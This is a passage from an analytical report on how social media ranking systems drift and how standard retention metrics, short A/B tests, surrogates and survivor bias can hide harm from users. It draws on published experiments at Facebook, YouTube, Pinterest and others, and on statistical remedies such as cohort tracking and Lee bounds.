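Gauthier and colleagues provide some independent evidence from X. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82.1% of those who switched to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed. Among people who started on the ranked feed, the figures were 78.9% for those who switched and 80.5% for those who stayed, a difference that chance could explain. On the study's broader index of engagement, switching ranking off had an effect of −0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for switching it on. The two estimates are too uncertain to show that one effect is larger than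 the other. These measures are also self-reported.

The platforms' results reflect the whole ranking system, including its quality terms, so engagement predictions may not account for all of the effect. Like other experiments on individual users, these experiments did not measure effects on creators.

People's past use of a ranked feed also complicates the comparison. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a May 2018 internal Facebook presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" Its author wrote that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook disables ranking, but also argued that ranking had let people add friends with almost no downside, because people with no shared interests rarely see each other's posts. If Facebook switches to a chronological feed, someone who has added hundreds of acquaintances this way will suddenly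 see all their posts. The experiments therefore show what happens when a company takes ranking away from people who have adapted to it, which may be worse than if they had never had it.

Even a large advantage over chronological order is weak evidence about whether a ranked feed has drifted. If switching to a chronological feed cuts time spent by 20%, people spend 25% more time on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. If drift then reduced time spent on the ranked feed by 5%, that feed would still be about 19% ahead.

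### When early results point the wrong way

Four older experiments are the usual examples of results that changed direction. Sigerson et al. and Cunningham et al. describe them second-hand, so the last column gives the original source.

| Change | Early result | Later result | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Less activity after two years | An internal document from 2019 and a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz |
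| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year | A 2022 post by Meta's analytics team |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months | YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, quoted in a 2017 book by John Doerr |
| Bing deliberately showed worse search results | People worked harder to refine their searches | People came back less often | A 2013 conference paper by Song, Shi and Fu |

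In the Facebook quality test, the biggest effects came from switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and "ad farms". The early and late results come from different sources, and neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Sigerson and colleagues say how large the later fall was. Facebook was also changing the rest of its ranking during those two years. The experiment is good evidence that an early gain can turn into a loss, but it can't show how big a loss to expect elsewhere.

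The notification test suggests a similar explanation, though it did not involve feed ranking. Each notification can bring someone back that day, but people who get many irrelevant ones learn to ignore them.

Bing's experiment shows the mechanism most clearly. People who got poor results first tried harder to complete the same task, then gradually lost confidence in the search engine. If Bing had counted extra searches as engagement, worse results would have looked like an improvement. Unlike the other cases, this one has different measures for the early and late results. YouTube had a similar experience in 2012, when it began to rank by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported higher retention in the long run.

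In a more recent experiment, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on these sites and saw fewer posts and advertisements. Their own posts became less toxic, and they used other social media more. Six weeks was too short to tell whether they would eventually have returned more often, as YouTube's users did. The increased use of other sites also means that a platform could lose users by removing toxic posts while its competitors keep them, even if removing them from every platform would not reduce overall social media use.

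### How rare are reversals?

The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop suspected that the literature exaggerates how common reversals are, because surprising results are more interesting to publish. Most of them considered reversals rare. Apart from cases involving content quality, the experts expected reversals mainly in games that push players too hard to spend money and in some pricing tests.

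The best evidence for relying on short experiments comes from 200 A/B tests at Netflix. In 95% of them, the company would have made the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

Both findings are compatible with serious mistakes. A 5% disagreement rate means ten of the 200 Netflix tests, and the tests that agreed include changes the company would have rejected both times. If Netflix would have launched 40 of the changes after two weeks, and all ten disagreements were among them, a quarter of those launches would have been wrong. The actual share could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the 95% agreement rate. Netflix also chooses what goes into its catalogue, so it probably has less of the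 clickbait that caused trouble for Facebook. Microsoft's standard was strict, since a real reversal wouldn't count if the test was too small to detect the effect at either the start or the end.

Two months may also be too soon to judge the effect. Facebook's quality test still showed a gain after one month but a loss by two years, and the published accounts don't specify when the result changed.

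The record is probably biased in both directions. Surprising reversals are more likely to become public, which makes them seem common, but companies end most tests before a reversal could appear. After two weeks, a company launches a change that looks good, often ending the comparison, and abandons one that looks bad. If YouTube had decided at three weeks, it would have judged the demotion of tabloid-style videos a failure.

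Sigerson and colleagues add that companies are especially likely to end obviously bad changes early, which leaves much less long-run data on changes that looked harmful at first. This matters especially for content quality, because removing popular but poor content often reduces activity at the start.

A company could estimate how often results reverse by choosing completed tests at random and continuing them for a year, whatever their early results. If it continued 50 tests and found no reversals, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Such a study would be far more informative than another collection of memorable cases. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

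### How much of the effect a short test can see

Even when an effect never changes sign, a short test can badly understate it. People don't usually abandon a service after one bad session, so changes in retention take time to build up. Workshop participants said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users has a half-life of around a month, meaning it takes about that long to reach half its final size.

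If the effect approaches its limit exponentially, the share it has reached after t days is:

share = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

Many tests report the average effect over the whole test rather than the effect on the last day. That average is lower still because it includes the early days, when the effect is small.

| Length of test | Share of the final effect on the last day | Average share over the test |
|---|---|---|
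| 7 days | 15% | 8% |
| 14 days | 28% | 15% |
| 30 days | 50% | 28% |
| 90 days | 88% | 58% |

Suppose a ranking change will eventually reduce daily active users by 1%, but the reduction is only 0.15% on the last day of a one-week test. The number of users needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size, so the one-week test would need about 34 times as many users as a 90-day test, if the measure were equally noisy in both. Finding "no significant effect on retention" after a week is therefore weak evidence that the change is harmless.

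A one-month experiment is only a rough guide to long-term effects. At Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months, which implies that such effects take two months or more to reach half their full size. Other effects shrink as novelty wears off. Pinterest's badges, meant to draw people back to the service, raised daily active users by 7% soon after launch, but the gain later fell to 2.5%.

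Facebook's tests of chronological feeds show that a projection can greatly underestimate the loss. With a one-month half-life, a 3% fall in time spent after ten days implies an eventual fall of about 14.5% and an average fall of about 8% over three months. The 2020 experiment found an average fall of 20%, more than twice the projection. The mismatch isn't surprising, because the feeds and participants were different and the half-life referred to daily users rather than time spent.

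The formula also can't produce a reversal, because an effect that grows towards a limit keeps its sign. To get a reversal, an immediate effect has to compete with a slower one in the opposite direction:

effect = a + b × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

Suppose showing more sensational posts immediately raises activity by 0.3%, but disappointment with them gradually lowers it by 0.5%. After two weeks, activity is up by 0.16% and the change looks like a success. The gain disappears after about 40 days, and activity eventually settles 0.2% below where it started. Multiplying the two-week result by any positive number to estimate the long-term effect would therefore give the wrong sign.

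### Surrogates

Companies can't wait a year before every launch, so they use surrogates, which are short-run measures that predict a long-run effect. The simplest surrogate is the short-run version of the outcome itself, such as using daily active users in the second week to predict daily active users after six months. Workshop participants said it is often hard to beat with more elaborate methods. They mostly judged a method by whether it led to the right launch decision, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

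A company can also combine several measures into a surrogate index:

predicted long-run effect = β₁ × (effect on sessions) + β₂ × (effect on saves) + …

Each β represents how strongly a short-run measure predicts the long-run outcome. For the prediction to be right, several assumptions have to hold.

The change must affect long-run retention only through the measures in the index. Suppose a 1% rise in sessions normally leads to a 0.5% rise in retention. A new ranking rule promotes quarrels and raises sessions by 0.4%, so the index predicts that retention will rise by 0.2%. If the quarrels also slowly wear people out and lower retention by 0.5%, retention actually falls by 0.3%. A permanent ranking change makes this problem more likely because it keeps affecting people after the test ends.

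The weights must also reflect cause and effect. People with plenty of free time use a service heavily this week and are likely to be using it in six months, so heavy use and retention will be correlated even if extra use this week doesn't make anyone stay. Pandora compared methods that rely on such correlations with a 21-month experiment. The estimates from these methods were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed statistical controls. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, found the same problem in studies that compare people who choose different options for themselves. All but one of the estimates had the opposite sign to the result of a randomised experiment.

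Weights learned from past experiments are more trustworthy, but few companies have enough long experiments to estimate them. Chance can also distort the estimates. If the users in one group happen to be unusually active, that group will have higher numbers in both the short run and the long run. Across many experiments, this makes the short-run measure seem to predict the long-run outcome even if no change had any effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half and compare the short-run effect in one half with the long-run effect in the other, so that the same luck can't influence both.

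Finally, the surrogate must still predict retention under the new change, and drift makes that less likely. Suppose replies in January mostly come from friendly conversations and predict that people will return. If a year of launches that reward replies fills the feed with arguments, replies in December may no longer predict retention. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that uses activity on the seventh day to predict activity on the sixtieth. The team could raise seventh-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would have no reason to expect the same long-run benefit.

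Biased surrogates can still be useful. Two organisations at the workshop found that launch decisions based on them generally agreed with the long-run results. But few companies have enough long experiments to detect when a surrogate stops working, and the usual error margins don't include this risk. An auditor should ask when a company last checked its surrogate against a long experiment, and whether that experiment involved the same kind of change.

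### Ranking trained for retention

Some companies have tried to build retention into their ranking systems. Return visits are hard to trace to particular posts, so engineers usually have the system optimise a surrogate, some earlier behaviour that predicts a return.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest looked for behaviour that precedes more frequent use. Its engineers studied people who had used the service on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving posts and exploring related ones were good signs of this change. Clicking on many posts was a bad sign once the engineers adjusted for how much each person had seen, though it had looked like a good one before the adjustment. Cunningham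 and colleagues' workshop had reached a similar view, that actions which take more time, effort or intention are usually more valuable for retention.

These findings are correlations, and the model behind them was only moderately accurate. Shown one user who became more active and one who didn't, it would correctly pick the one who did 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pinterest therefore tested the resulting ranking terms on random groups of users. The table shows the results for its home feed. A successful session is a visit in which the user does at least one meaningful thing, such as saving or searching.

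| What the new term does | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards posts that lead to later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalises posts that people open and quickly abandon | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Rewards posts outside a person's usual interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The first term also raised weekly active users by about 0.1%, and a version for notifications raised them by 0.11%. These gains are small, but 0.1% of a large platform's users is still a lot of people. The tests ran for only three to four weeks, so they can't show whether the gains grew or faded over the following months.

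The first version of Pinterest's penalty for abandoned posts counted a post as abandoned if anyone left it in under a second. Overall results for the home feed improved, but when the engineers measured for longer, retention was falling among less active users. The penalty had also drawn activity away from other parts of the service. Half a second worked better as the cut-off for less active users. With separate cut-offs for more and less active users, the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups over a month-long test.

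A company that looked only at the first overall result would have kept the harmful version. Heavy users produce most of the activity on many services, so their results can easily outweigh losses among people closer to leaving. An auditor should ask for retention results grouped by how active users were before the test began.

A test on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching service, shows how hard it can be to detect a benefit. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) found in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* that job seekers who had received few messages from recruiters were more likely to leave. They gave a ranking boost to people with fewer than three recent messages if their predicted chance of a match was reasonably high. From 10 November to 8 December 2025, about 3,000 recruiters saw the adjusted ranking and about 3,000 saw the ordinary one.

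Job seekers shown the adjusted ranking had 4.3% lower odds of stopping use of the service, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). The data are consistent with odds anywhere from about 10% lower to about 1% higher.

The design made a real effect harder to detect. The researchers randomly assigned recruiters, not job seekers, so about two-thirds of the job seekers in each group also appeared in the other. These people had the same outcome in both groups and therefore added nothing to the difference between them. Among job seekers who appeared in only one group, the odds of leaving were 5.2% lower with the adjusted ranking, but that sample was much smaller and the result was also not significant. A longer test that kept the two groups separate could show whether the adjusted ranking affects retention.

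Ranking for retention can cause value drift. To promote posts outside people's usual interests, Pinterest doubled the weight of training examples in which someone had engaged with such a post. If the ranking keeps favoring these posts, that counts as drift. Wang and colleagues report that more people engaged with two or more kinds of interest. They don't report which subjects gained or lost, so an auditor would have to measure that separately.

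### What is known about drift itself

No company appears to have published an experiment that kept a random group of users on last year's ranking system and reported how many were still active. Some companies may have such results, since they judge teams using holdouts that last six to twelve months. Outsiders have only comparisons with chronological feeds and tests of individual changes, and neither shows what a year of drift does to retention.

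Adding up the individual tests doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a company launches 100 changes in a year, and each raises daily active users by 0.016% after two weeks, for a total gain of 1.6%. If every effect grows towards its final value with a one-month half-life, the eventual gain is about 5.8%. But if each change combines a quick gain with a slower loss, in the same proportions as the earlier example of sensational posts, the eventual result is a loss of 2%. The company would have the same 100 test reports in both cases. It might not see the difference in its total number of users either, because competitors, seasons and marketing can easily move that number by more than a few per cent.

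The effect of drift on retention probably depends on its direction. Facebook's quality test is the closest available evidence on drift towards worse content, because it removed several quality terms at once. It suggests that activity may rise for a while and then fall. YouTube's experience suggests that drift towards better content could do the opposite. Both are single cases from years ago, and neither gives a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

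Other kinds of drift may have no detectable effect on retention. A feed could move from sport to politics, or from one party to another, while people keep visiting as often. Stable retention is therefore no evidence that a ranking system hasn't drifted.

A holdout on the old system would measure a year of changes together, so it couldn't isolate drift. The newer system may also be faster or better at predicting what each person likes, and those improvements could hide a loss caused by the new mix of content. A company could add a third group that gets the current system with a correction that restores the old mix. It could use a frozen model to estimate what that mix would be, given the posts now available. Comparing this group with other users would come much closer to measuring the effect of drift alone, although the correction might sometimes show people less relevant posts.

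Such a test would have to be long and fairly large. Suppose drift eventually changes retention by 0.5%, with half of the remaining change appearing each month, and the standard deviation of the retention measure equals its average. After 90 days the effect would be about 0.44%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing the corrected group with a much larger group of other users, the company would need about 410,000 people in the corrected group, or just under 1% of users on a platform with 45 million.

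## How departing users hide harm in standard metrics

Suppose 1,000 people use a service. In a survey, 700 of them rate it 8 out of 10 and 300 rate it 4, so the average is 6.8. The ranking system then drifts away from what the 300 like. Their rating falls to 3, and half of them leave. The next survey reaches the 850 people who remain:

(700 × 8 + 150 × 3) ÷ 850 = 7.1

The average has gone up, although nobody likes the service more than before and 300 people like it less. If the 150 who left had also answered and rated the service 3, the average would have been 6.5. This error, called survivor bias, arises when averages cover only the users who stayed.

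Users usually leave gradually, and new users replace many of them, so a company can miss a loss that it would notice if 15% of its users left at once. Survivor bias can also distort A/B tests, because a test can include only people who are still using the service when it starts.

### A model of users who join and leave

Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, uses a simple mathematical model to show how a test on current users can approve a change that shrinks the service. In each period, which could be a month, the same number of new users join. At the end of the period, each user either stays or leaves for good:

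chance of leaving = (1 − q) × (1 − e)

Here q is the quality of the recommendations a user gets, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company might measure it by how often people finish the videos it recommends. The other term, e, is how loyal the user is for reasons the system can't observe.

The system serves some users better than others, with a quality of 0.75 for the "high" segment and 0.25 for the "low" segment. Loyalty is also either 0.75 or 0.25, which gives four types of user. In Ma's main example, the four types are equally common among new users.

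The number of users of each type eventually reaches a steady state, in which as many leave each month as join:

users of one type = number who join each month ÷ chance of leaving

If a million people join each month, 250,000 of them are loyal users in the high segment. Their chance of leaving each month is 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so their number settles at 4 million. All four types together total 7.11 million users.

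The company then develops an algorithm that raises quality in the low segment from 0.25 to 0.4375 and lowers it in the high segment from 0.75 to 0.703. The table shows the steady state before and after the change.

| Type of user | Chance of leaving each month | Average stay in months | Users (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High segment, loyal | 6.3% → 7.4% | 16.0 → 13.5 | 4.00 → 3.37 |
| High segment, less loyal | 18.8% → 22.3% | 5.3 → 4.5 | 1.33 → 1.12 |
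| Low segment, loyal | 18.8% → 14.1% | 5.3 → 7.1 | 1.33 → 1.78 |
| Low segment, less loyal | 56.3% → 42.2% | 1.8 → 2.4 | 0.44 → 0.59 |
| Everyone | 14.1% → 14.6% | 7.1 → 6.9 | 7.11 → 6.86 |

Before launching the algorithm, the company tests it for a month on a random sample of current users. Only half of new users belong to the high segment, but those users stay longer, so they make up three-quarters of the sample. Average quality in the test rises from 0.625 to 0.637:

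0.75 × 0.703 + 0.25 × 0.4375 = 0.637

The share of users who leave during the month falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. The test therefore looks like a success on both measures, and the company launches the algorithm.

The number of users first grows, reaching 7.15 million after two months. It stays above its original level until the seventh month, then continues to fall until it settles at 6.86 million, about 3.5% below that level. Average quality settles at 0.611.

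The test measures only the first month of departures, among a mix of users that the old algorithm produced. In that month, the new algorithm keeps about 125,000 low-segment users who would have left and loses about 94,000 high-segment users who would have stayed. The gain appears quickly because low-segment users come and go quickly, while the loss builds up for more than a year, as people who would have stayed for 16 months stay for 13 or 14. A larger test would not have helped, since Ma assumes a sample so large that chance plays no part.

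This result depends on several assumptions. The change has to help one segment and hurt the other, and in this set-up the low segment's percentage gain must be more than nine times the high segment's percentage loss. In the example, the gain is 75% and the loss is 6.25%. Ma also assumes that people who leave never return and that the number who join doesn't depend on quality. If happier low-segment users recommended the service to friends, the total might not fall. Differences in loyalty matter less, since the eventual loss would still be 3.5% if everyone were equally loyal.

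Ma did not fit the model to data from a real service, so the model shows that such a reversal is possible but not how often it happens. Most industry experts consider reversals rare, as the previous section described. If they do occur, they could accumulate, because Ma proves that whenever two segments receive different quality, some further change can pass the test and still reduce the eventual number of users.

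Average quality falls even though the typical person does not get worse recommendations. A new user is equally likely to belong to either segment, so a new user's expected quality rises from 0.50 to 0.57. The average among current users falls because low-segment users now stay longer and grow from 25% to 35% of the total. This is the reverse of the opening example, where departures made the average look better than it should. The company does end up with fewer users, but an auditor who cares about welfare would need to examine each segment separately.

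### Retraining on the people who stay

In Ma's model, an algorithm doesn't change after launch, but real ranking systems retrain on what users do, and people who have left provide no new data. A system can therefore get worse for the kinds of people who tend to leave, which drives away more of them.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this feedback loop. They describe the size of each group of users with a formula much like Ma's:

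users next round = (users now × share who stay) + new users

The share of a group's users who stay depends on how many errors the model makes for that group. Engineers usually train a model to minimise its average error across all the data, so larger groups have more influence on the model.

In one simulation, 1,000 new users joined each of two groups in every round, and users left in proportion to the model's error rate for their group. The groups started out equal in size, and the model's accuracy was high and similar for both. By chance, it sometimes made slightly more errors for one group, and a few more of that group's users left. The retrained model then favoured the other group. In most runs, the model's accuracy for one group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

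A company that tracked only overall accuracy might not notice the harm. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, a 2019 paper that restates this model, points out that overall accuracy can improve as the badly served group shrinks, because that group counts for less in the average.

Small differences in retention can greatly change who remains. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups join every month, and 95% of one group's users stay from month to month, compared with 90% of the other's. The first group settles at 200,000 users (10,000 ÷ 0.05) and the second at 100,000 (10,000 ÷ 0.10). *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula for users who join and leave. If the company then retrains its model on this two-to-one mix of users, the second group's retention may fall further.

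Zhang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a group whose share starts to shrink will keep shrinking. The main condition is that a group gets better service, and keeps more of its users, as its share grows. Three common fairness rules failed to stop the decline: applying the same cut-off score to both groups, approving the same proportion of each, and equalising their false positive rates.

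These rules failed because they equalise something other than what makes people leave. If people leave because of errors, equalising each group's average error keeps the groups in proportion to the numbers who join. Similarly, if a company ensures that two groups see equal amounts of hostile content in their feeds, this won't keep a group that is leaving because it rarely sees posts about its interests.

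A company often doesn't know which groups it serves badly. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore propose a training method called distributionally robust optimisation, which ignores cases with small errors and gives extra weight to those with the largest errors. In their simulation, it prevented the decline and kept accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with 1,000 online workers, who retyped tweets using an autocomplete system. Some workers received tweets in African-American English and others in standard American English. The researchers used the workers' answers to simulate how each group would grow or shrink over time. With the new method, median satisfaction in the African-American English group was 4.0 out of 5 instead of 3.7, and the share who would keep using the system was 85% instead of 70%. The new method made the other group's results slightly worse.

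This evidence is limited because the workers were typing other people's tweets and only said whether they would continue. The method could also backfire on a feed, since spammers or people with very erratic behaviour can produce large errors too. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can easily resemble a badly served minority.

Neither team observed the feedback loop on a live service. The loop should be weaker in a personalised feed if the model can learn one group's tastes without forgetting another's. The weights in a value model can be adapted to different groups less easily. If a company applies one comment weight to everyone and people who dislike arguments leave, the engineers' next tests of that weight will include fewer of those people. A higher weight may then look better than before.

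### Short tests over-represent heavy users

Even if nobody leaves, a short test gives too much weight to the most active users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half each have a 50% chance of visiting each day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, and two-thirds of them would be daily visitors.

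This can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a ranking change raises heavy users' satisfaction by 0.2 points and lowers light users' satisfaction by 0.3. The average falls by 0.05 points across all 200 users but rises by 0.03 among the 150 people in the test.

Longer tests include more light users, but the improvement can be slow. Someone who visits about one day in 30 has a 21% chance of appearing in a one-week test and a 38% chance in a two-week test. Wang, Gupta and colleagues find that when a service has many very light users, the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the test.

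They use this pattern to correct the estimate:

corrected effect = k × (estimate from k days) − (k − 1) × (estimate from k − 1 days)

If a 14-day test gives an effect of 1.10% and 13 of those days give 1.1077%, the corrected effect is 14 × 1.10 − 13 × 1.1077 = 1.00%. To reduce noise, the researchers leave out each day in turn and average the 13-day estimates. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was 0.022 too high, and the correction reduced the error to 0.002. When the simulated effect also faded as its novelty wore off, the correction reduced the error only from 0.037 to 0.013.

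The method assumes that the change being tested doesn't affect how often people visit, so it is unsuitable for a change that drives people away. It also assumes that users don't affect one another, which is why the researchers exclude social media. Before relying on the correction, an auditor can at least check whether the two groups were active on the same number of days.

A short test misses people who are inactive while it runs. Sigerson and colleagues note that the effect on these users may differ from the effect on everyone else, and that estimating it from the test requires further assumptions. Many of these users may be close to leaving, so their experience is especially relevant to retention.

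### New sign-ups can hide departures

Companies often report the total number of active users, which combines people who stayed with people who just joined. Suppose a service has 100,000 monthly active users, and each month 5% of them leave and 5,000 people join. If drift raises the monthly departure rate to 6% and the company increases its advertising to attract 6,000 new users a month, the total stays at 100,000, even though the average stay falls from 20 months to about 17.

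Without the extra advertising, the total would eventually fall to about 83,000, but only to about 95,000 in the first six months.

New users can also raise the average satisfaction score. In the opening example, if 150 new people join and rate the service 8, the company is back to 1,000 users with an average rating of 7.25, so both its user count and its satisfaction score look healthy.

A company that identifies people by browser cookies can make the opposite error, because someone who deletes their cookies looks like one user who left and another who joined. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, list unstable cookies alongside survivor bias among the problems that can distort long tests. Logged-in accounts are more reliable, although some people have several.

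### Following everyone from the start

The most direct remedy is to track a fixed cohort. The company lists everyone who was using the service on a certain date, or everyone it assigned to each group in an experiment, and keeps all of them in the calculation. A person who leaves counts as zero visits and zero minutes in every later month. New users go into a separate cohort, so they can't replace the people who left in the original cohort's figures.

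The total behind an average can also reveal a problem. In the opening example, the average rating rises, but the sum of all ratings falls from 6,800 to 6,050 because fewer people answer. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) recommends reporting the numerator and denominator of every ratio separately. In one Microsoft experiment it describes, engineers moved a block of links higher on the MSN home page. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but its click rate fell by 40% because views rose by 200%.

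The same team recommends checking that the number of users in each group matches the planned split. Running this check on the users who remain at the end of a test would show whether one group lost a larger share of its users than another.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, show how much the treatment of departures can matter. They simulated a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams. People click on the advertisements at first but later ignore them, and some leave. The researchers calculated the value of each version as:

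total value = sum over time of (clicks per active user × share of users still active)

In the first week, the advertisements had an effect of 0.32 on clicks. The estimated long-run effect per active user was close to zero, at 0.02, but the effect on total value, which accounts for departures, was −0.70. These figures come from 14 days of real click records to which the researchers added artificial effects, including the departures. The simulation shows that the calculation can detect a hidden loss, but not that such losses are common. The result also relies on projecting curves far beyond the 14 days, and clicks on advertisements measure value to the company rather than to users.

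An auditor can see which groups are losing users by drawing a survival curve for each one, which shows the share of its users who remain after each month. In the opening example, the curve for all users falls to 85%. Separate curves stay at 100% for the 700 satisfied users and fall to 50% for the other 300. The auditor should group users by what they were like before the change, since the change may affect their later behaviour.

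The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to calculate a survival curve, can include people who joined recently. Suppose 100 people join and ten leave in their first month. Of the 90 who remain, 30 joined too recently to have completed a second month. Six of the other 60 leave in their second month. The estimated share who stay for two months is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Counting only the 54 people known to have stayed for two months would greatly understate retention.

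*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a 28-day behavioural study, used these curves with a log-rank test, which checks whether two curves differ by more than chance would explain. It also compared the starting measurements of people who finished with those of people who dropped out. The same comparison would reveal the problem in the opening example, because it would show that the 850 people who stayed had an average rating of 7.3 before the drift, which then fell to 7.1.

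Fixed cohorts and survival curves work well for measuring visits and retention, but they can't measure how satisfied users are after they leave. Counting someone's satisfaction as zero because they left would be arbitrary, and some people may be better off after leaving. The company also has to define leaving, for example as 60 days without a visit, and some people will return after that.

### Estimating the missing answers

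To estimate satisfaction among everyone in the original cohort, an auditor can weight each group by its original size, as in the earlier correction for a changing audience. In the opening example, half of the 300 dissatisfied users remain, so each of them counts twice:

(700 × 8 + 150 × 2 × 3) ÷ 1,000 = 6.5

The estimate is now below the original 6.8, as it should be. But it is correct only if the people who left would have given the same ratings as similar people who stayed, and those who left may well have been unhappier. If they would have rated the service 2, the true average is 6.35. Weighting also requires a record of who belonged to each group before the drift, and it fails if everyone in a group leaves.

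An auditor who doesn't want to assume that the leavers resemble the stayers can calculate bounds instead. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) describes the simplest version for yes-or-no questions, which fills in every missing answer with "no" and then with "yes". On a scale from 1 to 10, the same approach gives:

- **Lowest possible average:** (6,050 + 150 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 6.2
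- **Highest possible average:** (6,050 + 150 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 7.55

This range includes the original 6.8, so the auditor can't tell from it whether satisfaction rose or fell. A modest assumption can narrow the range. If nobody who left liked the service more than before, their ratings were at most 4, and the average is at most 6.65. The auditor can then conclude that satisfaction fell without knowing the leavers' exact ratings.

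For randomised experiments, researchers often use a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that the method estimates the effect on people whose outcomes researchers would observe under either version. Suppose 1,000 people get the old ranking and 1,000 similar people get the drifted one. Everyone in the first group stays, and their average rating is 6.8. In the second group, 850 people stay, and their average rating is 7.1.

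Lee's method assumes that a change can make some users leave or make some users stay, but not both. In this example, it assumes that the drift doesn't retain anyone who would otherwise have left. People who would stay under either ranking therefore make up 85% of the old-ranking group, but the auditor doesn't know which 85%. Removing the 150 highest ratings from that group lowers its average to 6.6, and removing the 150 lowest raises it to 7.3. The effect of the drift on people who would stay either way is therefore between −0.2 and +0.5 points.

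The true effect on those people is −0.18, because 150 of the 850 lowered their rating by one point. An auditor can narrow the range by calculating the effect separately for groups defined before the experiment. Among the 700 satisfied users, nobody left and ratings didn't change. Among the other 300, everyone who stayed rated the service one point lower. Combining the two groups' results gives a single value, −0.18, though real groups are never this uniform.

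The one-direction assumption is risky for ranking changes, which can drive some people away and persuade others to stay. The new algorithm in Ma's model does both. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example where the assumption is only roughly true. The real effect is zero, but the calculated bounds of 0.02 to 1.46 exclude it.

Lee's method also leaves out people who left because of the change. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) compares the problem to a drug trial that can measure quality of life only in patients who survive. An auditor shouldn't judge a ranking system only by its effect on people who would stay either way, just as researchers can't judge the drug by the survivors' quality of life alone.

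Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, combined Lee bounds with a survey. In an experiment on an Indian video platform, 2 million people received randomly chosen posts while 6 million kept the ranked feed. People with a strong interest in toxic posts were more likely to leave when they lost the ranked feed, so comparing only the remaining users could have made random posts look better at reducing toxic behaviour than they were. The Lee bounds were narrow, which suggests that departures didn't explain the main results, assuming random posts didn't make some users more likely to leave and others less likely.

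Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 randomly selected users from the experiment about their behaviour outside the platform. The most affected users reported spending more time on other apps. The platform's records could have shown that these users used it less, but not where they went instead.

Of these remedies, only surveying people who have left provides new information about them, and the survey can be small. If 50 of the leavers in the opening example answered and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the average for all leavers would be uncertain by about 0.4 points. Because leavers are 15% of the original users, the average for the whole cohort would be uncertain by only about 0.06 points.

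Getting answers is harder, because people who have left may ignore the survey or forget what the feed was like. A company should therefore contact them soon after they stop visiting. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of the leavers reply and give an average rating of 3. If the others would have rated the service between 1 and 4, the average for all 1,000 original users is between 6.35 and 6.58, still below the 6.8 they gave before the drift.

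## Whether the users who stay are better off

Retention measures only how many people still use a service, even when the company's figures include every user who left. A company that treats retention as evidence of user welfare assumes that people keep using only what is good for them. That assumption can fail with a ranked feed, which people may keep using out of habit, because of what others are doing, or because they have no better alternative.

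### The case for trusting retention

Most social media is free, and nobody has to use it. Someone who has opened an app every day for a year has had hundreds of chances to stop, so the app probably gives them something they want. Services that get worse also tend to lose users, as Bing did when it deliberately showed poor search results.

People also value access highly. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), cites estimates that individual platforms provide US users with $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to people beyond what they pay for it. Researchers can estimate this by finding the smallest payment people would accept to give up a service for a few weeks.

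These estimates are good evidence that many people would rather have social media than lose it, but an auditor of drift needs to know whether this year's feed serves people as well as last year's. Someone might value a service at $50 a month in January and $20 in December but use it every day in both months, so retention might not change until the value fell to zero.

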